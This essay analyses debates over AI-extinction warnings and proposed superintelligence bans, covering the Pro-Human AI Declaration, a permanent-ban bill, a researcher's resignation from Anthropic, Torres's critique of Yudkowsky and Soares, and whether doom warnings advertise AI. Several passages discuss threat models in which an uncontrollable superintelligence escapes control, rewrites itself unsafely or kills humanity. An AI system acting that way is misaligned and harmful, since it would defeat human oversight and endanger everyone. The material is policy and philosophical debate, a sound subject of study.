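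### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) emphasised the range of supporters, from faith groups and conservative media figures to labour unions and progressive organisations. The endorsers were indeed varied, and included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, PauseAI and ControlAI. Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also endorsed it, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI and the institute's co-founders Tegmark and Tallinn.

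The declaration repeats the 2025 statement's conditional ban on superintelligence, but changes the required consensus from development "will be done" safely to it "can be done" safely. The new wording is weaker because scientists could agree that a safe method exists while doubting that a company in a hurry would use it.

Most of the declaration concerns other things, and many of its provisions resemble what Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", had asked for three years earlier. They wanted people to be able to recognise synthetic media, and the declaration would require clear labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. They also wanted accountability, and the declaration would make developers liable for defects and introduce criminal penalties for some executives. It also includes rights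 over personal data and a requirement that investigators be able to find out why an AI system caused harm.

The declaration still omits some of the critics' main concerns. It doesn't mention racial or sexual discrimination by AI systems, the subject Gebru became known for. It has a clause about sharing prosperity but none about the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content, although exploitative labour was one of the three priorities in the 2023 reply. Torres's complaint about marginalised people therefore still partly applies, even though unions endorsed the declaration.

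The declaration's position on posthumans is close to Torres's. Its preamble warns that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". Torres would dispute the word "fringe", because they consider this the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley. London Futurists endorsed the declaration even though the group's chair, David Wood, is a longtime transhumanist who hopes to alter humanity.

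Gebru, Torres and Bender were not on the list of endorsers as of May 2026, but other names on it are relevant to whether their allies could work with halt advocates. Globaia, which based its guide to the AGI race on Gebru and Torres's argument, endorsed the declaration, as did its director, Félix Pharand-Deschênes. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who helped to organise staff protests at Google before she left, also endorsed it. In 2023 she had told the *Guardian* that some of the people warning about AI could pause it themselves if they wanted to.

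We can't infer what Gebru or Torres thinks from either endorsement. But Globaia's shows that someone can accept the TESCREAL thesis and still treat halt advocates as allies of convenience, in this case by signing the same text as PauseAI, MIRI and Tallinn. This weakens the argument that the thesis rules out such an alliance. A critic on the left might still have refused to sign for an unrelated reason, such as not wanting to appear on a list with Bannon.

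### Sanders's bill

Sanders and Casar's bill of September 2026 goes further than the statement or the declaration, because it bans superintelligence with no provision for lifting the ban. It also defines superintelligence broadly enough to cover much of what people call AGI.

This makes the bill a better test of the critics' reasons than any of the letters. Torres reads Bostrom's definition of existential risk as implying that never building ASI would be an existential catastrophe, because the posthuman utopia would never arrive. A committed TESCREAList could support the conditional ban of 2025 as a way to survive until utopia, but should find a permanent ban intolerable. Torres therefore has good reason to prefer the bill. Gebru should like it too, because it would outlaw systems without a defined scope, which she thinks engineers cannot test. Bender's objection would still apply, since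 Congress would be banning something she regards as largely a marketing story.

None of the three is known to have taken a public position on the bill, so these are predictions from their arguments. An endorsement from Torres or Gebru would be strong evidence that they objected to the earlier calls because of the exit clause. If either attacked the bill for promoting fear of superintelligence, that would suggest they object to the warnings whatever the campaigners demand.

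### A resignation from Anthropic

The sixth case was a warning from one person, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported that he accused them and their competitors of acting irresponsibly. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not call it fake.

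The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. The complaint matters for classifying him, because someone who warns about superintelligence does not necessarily campaign for a halt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that others had said much the same before and received far less attention.

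In their newsletter two weeks later, Torres wrote that AI safety had gone mainstream thanks to "what appears to be a coordinated effort" by TESCREAL people to publicise the resignation. In November Torres went further and named Coxon, Bostrom, Nate Soares of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as members of the movement whom journalists keep giving a platform. Torres had been friends with Kokotajlo when Kokotajlo was a graduate student, so their judgement of him rests partly on personal knowledge.

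There is less evidence about Coxon. Even if people coordinated the publicity, that would show only that they wanted the warning to spread, as campaigners generally do, not what Coxon himself hopes for. His post expressed fear of superintelligence and anger at two companies, and many people outside the movement share both.

*Red Lines* (Wallens, 2026) uses the TESCREAL thesis even more broadly. Wallens discusses the chief executives of AI companies together with whistleblowers who have left those companies, and doubts that either group's warnings are the public service they appear to be. But the two groups have different incentives. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe keeps the job and the shares, whereas Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested and no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".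 He also said he was leaving the industry.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. This appalled the computer scientist and author Cal Newport, who titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Newport's anger at the company did not rely on any theory of posthumans. He took the warning at face value and asked why a company that believed it was still in business, whereas Torres asked who was publicising it.

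### Whether the objections softened

Torres showed no sign of softening as the campaigners' demands grew. In 2023 Torres complained that the signatories ignored marginalised people. In September 2026 Torres made a much graver charge, writing that the ultimate aims of AI safety are "broadly pro-extinctionist", their term for views that consider it acceptable or desirable for posthumans to replace the human species. The same article recalls that the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed broad moratoria on dangerous technologies in 2000, and says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky found the idea of never developing them completely unacceptable. On this account, support for a halt in 2026 does not show that the movement has changed its mind, because it never rejected temporary bans.

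However, Torres limited the charge to AI safety "as traditionally conceived", and the history they tell is about Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the field's early years. A teachers' union that wants superintelligence banned has no connection with that history. Torres could therefore treat the coalition's newer members differently without contradicting the September article, although Torres's remarks about Coxon show how quickly they can group a newcomer with the traditional AI safety camp.

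Gebru and Bender's public reactions to these calls come almost entirely from 2023. Nothing suggests that either has moved towards the campaigners since then, but without a response to the later texts it would be rash to say that they reject them for the same reasons. Stronger demands were never likely to weaken Bender's objection, since asking for a ban on superintelligence implies a bolder claim about the technology than asking for a six-month pause. But her objection has become harder to defend. In March 2023 she and Gebru could describe human-competitive AI as imaginary, whereas by September 2026 the president of OpenAI was saying that one of the company's models might qualify as AGI.

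## Torres's case against Yudkowsky and Soares

Unlike Bender, who sees superintelligence as mostly a marketing story, Torres thinks it could kill everyone and wants nobody to build it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published a bestselling book with that message, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. Torres still attacked it a month later in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, the fullest critique by a TESCREAL critic of people who campaign for a halt.

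Torres objects to what Yudkowsky and Soares hope for if the danger passes, and to their leaving that hope out of the book. Torres treats their fear as sincere. As evidence, Torres mentions that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement savings because it expects ASI to arrive before they retire.

### The argument step by step

Torres did not number the steps, but the argument has four premises:

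1. Yudkowsky and Soares want a conditional ban. Once safety research has caught up, they want people to build ASI.
2. MIRI confirmed this in 2024, when it wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic.
3. When the two warn of human extinction, they mean that the species might vanish without leaving worthy posthuman successors. The end of *Homo sapiens* as such does not trouble them.
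4. An ASI that its makers could control would therefore also end the species, because they would use it to create a posthuman civilisation.

Torres concludes that the human species would die out whether or not anyone could control the ASI.

The last step of Torres's argument is the weak one, because people can be indifferent to the end of their species without doing anything to cause it. Torres therefore also has to show that posthumans would get rid of humans or let them die out.

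### MIRI's footnote

The 2024 passage is a footnote to the heading "The Objective: Shut it Down" in a communications strategy on MIRI's website. MIRI writes that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". It wants humanity to build them, but "only once we know how to do so safely". Torres quotes the footnote accurately, and its placement makes it stronger evidence for Torres's case, because MIRI attached it to the demand that Torres thinks readers will misunderstand.

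So Yudkowsky and Soares do want a conditional ban, at least if MIRI speaks for them. Torres goes further and writes that they want ASI as quickly as possible. The footnote does not support this, and people who wanted that would not propose a halt that might last decades. It would be fairer to write that they want ASI as soon as it is safe.

Torres also calls the book's title dishonest, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares really mean ASI built in the near future. But MIRI's condition is about knowledge rather than dates. In its position statement, MIRI expects extinction if researchers build ASI "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and Yudkowsky and Soares state much the same condition in their introduction. Torres's better point is that readers can't tell from this what Yudkowsky and Soares would do with better methods.

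In its communications strategy, MIRI proposed a short book for general audiences and a separate online reference for the nuance that the book would have to omit. This is normal for a popular book, but in the same document MIRI accused other organisations of watering down their message in public and promised to be blunter. By that standard, the book should have included a sentence about wanting ASI eventually.

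Still, MIRI has not hidden this view. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, repeated it in May 2026 in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, where he said it would be great to have a superintelligence that people could "properly steer to positive ends". Bourgon was not answering Torres. He said that most of the great improvements in human welfare came from people using their intelligence to develop new technology, and that a far more intelligent system could produce many more of them. He did not mention posthumans in giving this reason, and someone could want ASI for medicine and abundance while being horrified by the future that Torres describes.

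### Two meanings of extinction

Torres had set out the distinction behind the third premise four months earlier, in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*. Terminal extinction happens when the human species disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction is terminal extinction that leaves no successors, such as superintelligent AIs or genetically modified descendants. If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, the extinction would be both terminal and final. If people gradually moved their minds onto computers and the last biological human died in 2300, it would only be terminal.

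Torres distinguishes two kinds of pro-extinctionism. A small group called efilists want final extinction, because ending all life would end suffering. Others think that posthumans should replace humans. The philosopher Derek Shiller, for example, has argued that humanity should engineer its own extinction to free the planet's resources for artificial creatures with better lives. Torres also describes a milder position, "extinction neutralism", held by people who do not care whether humans survive once posthumans exist. Torres places nearly all TESCREALists between neutralism and pro-extinctionism, and thinks the difference would hardly matter in practice.

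The word "humanity" raises a similar problem. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, both longtermists, have defined "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Bostrom once defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an ASI that had killed everyone. Yudkowsky can't be using Bostrom's definition, because the outcome he warns about would then not count as extinction. Torres thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares use something like the first definition but does not quote a definition from either of them.

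One line that Torres quotes from Yudkowsky and Soares partly supports Torres's case. They write that humanity should not go extinct and be "replaced by something bleak", which leaves open whether they would object to a replacement that wasn't bleak. In a 2024 update on its mission, MIRI described its people as caring "deeply about humanity and its future", but this can't settle the matter because the two sides dispute what "humanity" means.

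### What Yudkowsky said

Torres's main evidence for the third premise comes from three conversations. In late 2024 Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not fear a better organism replacing him. "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better," he said. This directly supports Torres's reading, since Yudkowsky objects only to the quality of the replacement.

The second conversation was with Daniel Faggella, whom Torres calls an outright extinctionist. Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to bring about godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun. He also insisted that this was not "the trade-off we are faced with". Torres reports this disclaimer when introducing the quotation, but a few paragraphs later writes that Yudkowsky would sacrifice all of humanity for this utopia, omitting the disclaimer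 and the conditions.

Yudkowsky's answer is still alarming. Most people would refuse to sacrifice eight billion others for strangers who don't exist yet, and anyone deciding whether to trust him might reasonably want to know that he would not refuse. But his answer is about what he would choose if there were no other way, so it doesn't show what he wants when there are alternatives.

The third conversation is the most useful because Yudkowsky describes a future he hopes for. He asks whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once people could have enhanced ones, and compares this, in language Torres calls deeply offensive, to deliberately having a disabled child. He then imagines "beings of light" living on a computer powered by the Sun, and says people might be sentimental enough to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep the planet as a park.

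Torres takes the remark about the park as a callous proposal to eliminate humanity. Yudkowsky may only have meant that people would live somewhere else, such as on the computer he had just described. Earlier in the passage, he says he sees the case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without upgrades to their brains. Nobody has to die in that version, but if people who refuse the upgrades have no children like themselves, biological humanity will eventually end. So even the mildest reading supports Torres's claim that terminal extinction does not trouble Yudkowsky.

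All three quotations are Yudkowsky's, and Torres offers nothing comparable from Soares. Soares co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky about the dangers of ASI, but that does not mean he agrees with Yudkowsky's remarks about children and parks.

These quotations are not enough to support the fourth premise. Torres usually argues that posthumans would have no use for a species that takes up space and resources. But Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so posthumans who had captured the rest could leave the planet alone and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky has argued that an indifferent superintelligence would not spare Earth even that much sunlight. Whether posthumans would spare humanity therefore depends on whether they would care about humans. Torres suspects they would not, but gives no argument for this.

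### Why the end of the species would be bad

Torres sorts philosophical views about human extinction into three groups, which differ in how they would judge a disaster that kills more and more people until nobody is left. Nearly everyone agrees that such a disaster gets worse with each death. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only in so far as people suffer or die early, so the badness stops growing once everyone is dead. On a further-loss view, the last death makes the disaster much worse, because all the happiness, art and science of future generations is lost too. Most pro-extinctionists think the disaster itself is terrible but the empty world afterwards is an improvement.

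Torres is, with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist, and so has a simple objection to an ASI that kills eight billion people, whether by accident or to make room for posthumans. But if everyone freely chose to have posthuman children and the last ordinary humans died of old age, the species would disappear without anyone suffering or dying early. A strict equivalence theorist would have no objection to that outcome.

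Torres does not hold the equivalence view strictly, and has some sympathy for a further-loss view that they call humanism. In the review, they write that people should value the human species as an end in itself, which is closer to humanism than to an equivalence view. So their objection to a peaceful, voluntary transition rests on the part of their ethics that they hold less firmly.

Torres could reply that the transition would not be voluntary. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) argued that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want ASI or digital posthumans to take over, and strongly doubted that they would change their minds once they understood the promised paradise. If so, a small group would impose its utopia on everyone else, and an equivalence theorist can object to the suffering that would cause. Consent is therefore central to the dispute, because it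 is much harder for Torres to condemn a campaigner who would accept posthumans only if people freely chose to become them than one who would impose the change.

### Where Torres agrees, and why the ban must be permanent

Torres agrees with more of the book than their tone suggests. They accept that an uncontrollable ASI would probably kill everyone by default, much as people destroy ant colonies to pave a road. They also write that efforts to build ASI should halt, "but not to buy time for 'AI safety' research to catch up". Torres clearly thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are making the right demand for the wrong reason.

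Torres had made this concession before. In an earlier *Washington Post* article, described in Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, Torres worried that an ASI told to establish world peace might launch every nuclear weapon. Torres concluded that AI research must slow down or even pause, and that governments should force researchers to do so if necessary. Yet in 2025 Torres claimed to be quite sceptical of the "AI doomer" stance. The two positions are compatible if the scepticism is about how soon anyone could build ASI, and in the review Torres wrote that ASI was nowhere near. They listed some of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts, including one from 1996 that put the singularity in 2021.

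By the time of the review, Torres no longer thought a pause was enough. They called for a permanent ban, as Stop AI does, arguing that even a controllable ASI would end the human species by helping posthumans replace it, and that nobody could control an ASI for long.

Torres bases the second reason on an argument from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. An ASI would keep learning and rewriting its own code, so its makers would need a guarantee that every future version would be as safe as the last. Yampolskiy thinks that is impossible.

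This argument works only if the risk stays roughly the same from one version to the next. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of making the system dangerous. After a million rewrites, the chance that it is still safe is about 37 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. But suppose the first rewrite carries a risk of 1 per cent and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, because a more capable system makes fewer mistakes. The total risk then stays below 2 per cent, however many rewrites there are. Physics rules out perpetual motion machines, but Yampolskiy's comparison does not show that anything rules out this second case.

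An ASI might also have good reason to get its rewrites right. If it cared about people, it would not want its next version to stop caring, because that version would work against what it wanted. The hard part would be getting the first version right, which is MIRI's unsolved problem. Torres is right not to assume that anyone will solve it. But Torres first writes that an uncontrollable ASI would "probably" kill everyone, then calls annihilation "inevitable" if anyone ever builds an ASI. Yampolskiy's analogy is too weak to support the stronger claim.

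A permanent ban also assumes that people can refrain from building ASI. Torres used to doubt this. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalled reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in about 2006. Torres first thought that perhaps nobody should develop the technologies it described, but the book eventually convinced Torres that nothing could stop ASI. They embraced the singularity and later worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's next book about it. Torres now rejects the idea that ASI is inevitable and is founding an institute to oppose the TESCREAL worldview.

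### From one book to the whole field

In September 2026, Torres extended the argument from Yudkowsky and Soares to the whole field of AI safety, charging that it is broadly pro-extinctionist. The case depends on Torres's reading of Bostrom, in which an existential catastrophe is anything that prevents the posthuman utopia. Alignment means making sure that ASI does not cause an existential catastrophe, so Torres concludes that it means getting ASI to bring about the utopia.

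Torres's conclusion doesn't follow, because an ASI could avoid preventing a utopia without creating one. A system that cures diseases, shuts down when told to and does not colonize space would be misaligned on Torres's definition, because it does not deliver the utopia. MIRI's concept of inner alignment applies to any chosen goal, including a modest one. Torres is more convincing on what the field's founders wanted than on what "alignment" means.

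Torres limited the charge to the field's traditional aims, so it does not apply to a researcher who wants AI systems to behave well and has no plans for posthumans. But that limit is about where the aims came from, and Torres would still have to find out what each person wants.

In October Torres discussed "AI successionism", a term journalists had begun to use. Successionists see AIs as humanity's rightful heirs and think it wrong even to align them with human values. Torres complains that the term obscures a more common view. Torres says most TESCREALists want posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, so they hope to merge with machines or upload their minds rather than hand the world to AIs with no such link to them. Torres considers both groups pro-extinctionist and puts Yudkowsky among those who reject successionism. This fits Yudkowsky's hopes for enhanced children, but fits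 less well with his answer to Faggella, in which the godlike beings need not have been human.

Under this distinction, halt advocates would not satisfy Torres by attacking only the replacement of humans by AIs, because they might still want to become posthuman.

Torres's October article on war gives better evidence for a claim that the review had supported only by inference, that people in the movement would reject a permanent ban. It quotes an open letter by Scott Alexander, a prominent Rationalist blogger who wants to give scientists the time and resources to solve alignment. Alexander writes that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". This is a stronger statement than MIRI's footnote, but it shows Alexander's view, not Yudkowsky's or Soares's.

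In November, Torres called the end of the species under an aligned ASI the "likely outcome" in one place and almost certain in another. The difference matters because someone who expects ASI to cure diseases could place great value on a small chance of coexistence.

### Three votes

To see when the dispute would affect policy, suppose a legislature votes on ASI three times. MIRI's supporters want a conditional ban, and Torres wants a permanent one.

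| Situation | Motion | MIRI's supporters | Torres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, when nobody knows how to align ASI | Ban its development | For | For |
| Scientists declare alignment solved | Lift the ban | For, if the evidence convinces them | Against |
| Someone shows that control is impossible | Make the ban permanent | Probably for | For |

Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares would all vote for the ban today. They might disagree over an amendment to delete the exit clause, but if it failed, Torres would still have good reason to prefer a ban with the clause to no ban.

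The split comes once scientists declare alignment solved, though it might not come immediately, since MIRI would probably be among the first to doubt a declaration from the AI companies. Bourgon also told Clearer Thinking that controlling a superintelligence would give its owner enormous power, and that this worried him separately from extinction. Some of MIRI's supporters might therefore want to know who would own the system before they voted to lift the ban.

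Torres would vote against lifting the ban on two grounds that are in tension. If nobody can control an ASI, the scientists who say they can are mistaken and the posthuman utopia will never arrive, so there is no need to worry about what Yudkowsky would do with one. The danger is that people will believe the scientists. This is the best argument for a permanent ban, and it has nothing to do with transhumanism. It should worry MIRI too, because a conditional ban is only as good as the judgement of whoever decides whether the condition has been met.

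If someone showed that ASI was impossible to control, MIRI's condition for lifting its ban could never be met, and the ban would in practice be permanent. MIRI would presumably side with Torres but regret the result. A longtermist who simply maximises expected value might not side with Torres. Let *h* be the value of a future without ASI, *U* the value of the posthuman utopia, and *p* the chance that an uncontrolled ASI creates the utopia by luck. If extinction counts as zero, this longtermist will gamble on building ASI whenever *p* × *U* is greater than *h*.

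Longtermists have estimated that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. Carl Sagan calculated that about 500 trillion more humans would live if the species lasted another ten million years on Earth. If every life counts equally, giving up Sagan's future for a chance at the digital one looks worthwhile as long as the chance of success is better than about one in 2 × 10^43. Hardly anyone would accept such odds, but the arithmetic shows why Torres distrusts people who reason about the future by adding up lives.

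Supporting a halt today doesn't show whether someone would gamble later. Even a pure maximiser should want to wait now, because more research might improve the odds, and would disagree with everyone else only once waiting no longer helped. Yudkowsky's answer to Faggella suggests that he would not gamble, since he made the trade-off conditional on a reliable way of getting the beings he wanted.

### Joining the demand without the philosophy

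Torres shares the demand for a halt but treats its best-known advocates as opponents. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, the literary scholar Lee Konstantinou cites Torres's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and agrees that they play down their transhumanism, which he also rejects. But he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss them.

Konstantinou is not convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares's case for certain doom. Yudkowsky puts the odds at 99.5 per cent and Soares above 95. Konstantinou objects that they slide from the claim that an AI would seek some power to the claim that it would seek as much as it could get. He points out that wanting to cross the street does not compel him to conquer the city. He is more afraid that alignment will work and that powerful systems will serve a few chief executives, investors and military leaders. Torres also fears success, but Konstantinou's version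 is easier to defend because it needs no prediction about posthumans and concerns people who already exist and have said they want to automate most human work.

Soares compares the AI race to a car speeding towards a cliff. Konstantinou adds that the passengers can agree to stop the car without agreeing on what is wrong with the driver, so people who worry about jobs, the environment or extinction might work together. He finds it hopeful that Yudkowsky, a self-described "small-l libertarian", now calls for global regulation.

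Konstantinou also explains why the coalition might break up. How much people will sacrifice for a ban depends on how likely they think extinction is. Yudkowsky and Soares would enforce theirs by destroying rogue data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war, because they expect everyone to die otherwise. Someone who joined out of concern about wages probably wouldn't agree to that. Inspecting large data centres also wouldn't be enough forever. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so far more efficient AI must be possible, and a dangerous system might one day run somewhere too small for inspectors to find. Preventing that could require surveillance of almost everyone. Konstantinou therefore thinks a coalition would eventually have to decide how seriously it takes the risk of extinction.

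Torres condemns the willingness to risk nuclear war, but would also face the question of enforcement. The permanent ban they want would have to hold through every future improvement in efficiency, and they do not explain how anyone would enforce it.

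## Whether warnings of extinction have helped the AGI companies

Torres treats Yudkowsky's fear of ASI as sincere, but sincere people can still help the companies they fear. Critics who think AI safety has done so argue that people who feared AGI helped start the race to build it, and that warnings of extinction now work as advertising because they make AI look so powerful. These two claims need separate evidence, because someone who helped DeepMind find its first big investor in 2010 could still be doing the companies real damage today.

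### How DeepMind and OpenAI began

In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that his "first allegiance" was to the Singularity rather than humanity, and two years later he founded the Singularity Institute to help bring it about, as Konstantinou recounts. He then decided that an ASI without human values would kill everyone. But he kept talking about ASI, and some of the people who listened wanted to build it. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak. Legg met his co-founder Demis Hassabis at a lecture about safety, as Hassabis's biographer told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*.

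In 2010 Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky organised. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, had spent a year planning to use chess to get Thiel's attention. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind, making Thiel its first major investor. Few people were interested in AI in 2010, so the introduction may have mattered more than the size of the investment suggests.

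OpenAI grew out of a quarrel about the same danger. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page described a future in which people merge with intelligent machines. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with several researchers later that year. Mallaby says their early discussions were "all about safety", particularly about being safer than DeepMind. Metz and colleagues add that Musk was also motivated by anger at losing DeepMind, in which he had invested, to Google. Amodei and others later left OpenAI because they thought it was becoming too commercial, and founded Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls.

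Altman later wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He also said Yudkowsky played a part in the decision to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Other sources offer some support for Altman's account. Transformer's *Book Review* describes the young Greg Brockman as an avid reader of Yudkowsky, and Torres quotes a New York Times profile from November 2026 to show how much Yudkowsky and Kurzweil shaped Amodei's outlook.

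It is still hard to believe that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else." In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. They then auctioned themselves to technology companies. Baidu and Google bid the price up to $44 million, and the three chose Google. These companies wanted neural networks because the networks worked, and would have wanted them without Yudkowsky. He influenced the people who set out to build AGI specifically, at a time when most of the field thought the idea was silly.

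Salon (2024) argues that Tallinn, one of the first people to sign the pause letter, played "a crucial role in sparking and fueling the AGI race" through his investments, and adds that he met regularly with people at OpenAI. "Crucial" seems too strong for the DeepMind investment at least, because Tallinn has said that his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

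### What the history shows about people who want a ban

DeepMind's founders agreed with Yudkowsky that AGI would be dangerous, but they concluded, wrongly in his view, that understanding the risks made them the right people to build it. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, told Metz and colleagues that the aim was to reduce the technology's downsides and not "to eliminate them or pause their development". Anyone who campaigns for a halt rejects this reasoning.

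What happened to DeepMind's safeguards also supports the campaigners. When the founders sold the company, they turned down a larger personal payout from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg would not agree to ban military use of DeepMind's technology and let an independent board oversee its AGI work. Google accepted both conditions and paid $650 million. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* recounts that Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons. PauseAI and MIRI can argue for a treaty on the grounds that a careful founder's promises didn't bind the later owner.

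Yudkowsky judges OpenAI's founding more harshly than most of the company's critics do. He wrote that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that everything else the people involved had done was insignificant by comparison. He was not one of the founders, but if Altman is right that Yudkowsky influenced the decision, he is partly to blame by his own reckoning. Some Rationalists recall him conceding that he helped bring both companies into existence and made things worse by his own standards, though these recollections are second-hand. Others think such a judgment would be too harsh, because AGI would otherwise have come from firms that had never thought about the risk.

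henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, asks whether effective altruists' early insight about AI set them on a path to helping build it. I think this is the right way to put the historical charge, since it concerns judgement more than honesty. People who warned about a technology and watched their listeners go off and build it were bad at predicting what their warnings would do. A legislator might reasonably be cautious about their next prediction.

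But most campaigners had no part in this history. Meindertsma founded PauseAI 13 years after Thiel's party, and the nurses and teachers who worry about AI made none of the introductions. Someone's old connections also don't show what they are doing now. Torres isn't an accomplice of Anthropic for having once worked for Kurzweil, whose book Amodei was enthusiastically describing to a friend at Princeton in 2007.

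### Danger as advertising

The science writer Adam Becker argues that people who predict doom "serve the same interests" as people who expect superintelligence to solve every problem, according to Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. His *Atlantic* review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book was titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", as Karpf notes in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. A useful idiot serves a cause without realising it, so Becker does not need to accuse the two of lying.

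The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thinks the effect is unintended. In the *Times Literary Supplement*, he warned that Yudkowsky and Soares were probably empowering the companies by "accidentally hyping their wares". But he does not think people should ignore the danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a newsletter post sharing the review, he summed up his advice as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

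Bender and Hanna go further in *The AI Con*, arguing that while some people who sign statements about extinction are genuinely worried, others are running a con in which "the supposed danger of the systems is a splashy way to hype their power". They name Musk and Altman, who want investment for their companies, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, who in their view wants funding for his research centre. OpenAI had faced the same accusation in 2023, when Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* claimed that "[t]he paranoia is the marketing."

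Sebastian Benthall, who researches models of AI governance, is suspicious of the timing of the September 2026 warnings. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026), he pointed out that they came just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. He accepts that the worry about extinction is much older than the share offerings and motivated many of the labs' founders.

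Of these critics, only Wallens builds the argument on the TESCREAL thesis. She asks why companies that expect human extinction don't shut their systems down, and looks for the answer in the TESCREAL ideologies. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, also uses the acronym. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) mentions that some of her colleagues find it off-putting and that Becker prefers "the ideology of technological salvation". Bender and Hanna share the TESCREAL critics' contempt for longtermism, but their point about hype doesn't depend on that contempt, and neither do Marcus's and Benthall's. So one can reject all of Torres's views on posthumans and still think that campaigners advertise AI.

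### From a warning to money

The charge is true only if warnings convince people that AI is extremely powerful, and if this belief brings the companies either money or gentler treatment from governments.

Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of extinction make people more worried, but that doesn't show the warnings make people want to buy the companies' products.

The best example of a warning that raised money comes from a lunch at SpaceX in about 2012. Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars to escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. This is the mechanism that Bender and Hanna describe, but Hassabis was the head of a company looking for investors, not a campaigner against AGI.

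Larger sums have tended to follow demonstrations rather than warnings of extinction. Page wanted to buy DeepMind after he saw its system play Atari games. Bill Gates, who still kept in touch with Microsoft's chief executive, told Altman and Brockman that he would doubt language models until one passed an advanced biology test. In August 2022 they showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right.

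Companies also raise money by promising that AI will do extraordinary things. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Maréchal reports that much of its pitch depended on the claim that the industry was close to AGI or superintelligence. This is good evidence that belief in AI's power attracts investors, but poor evidence that fear does, because SpaceX was selling the hope of enormous profits. Investors who took the extinction warnings literally would have little reason to buy shares, so the warnings can help sell shares only to investors who believe AI will be powerful but ignore the claim that it will kill them.

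Warnings of extinction may have helped the AGI companies. Amazon advertised its assistant Alexa+ during the Super Bowl with a commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines it killing him in various ways. Amazon evidently did not think the idea of a murderous assistant would put customers off. But the commercial makes fun of the fear, so it may have worked by reassuring people.

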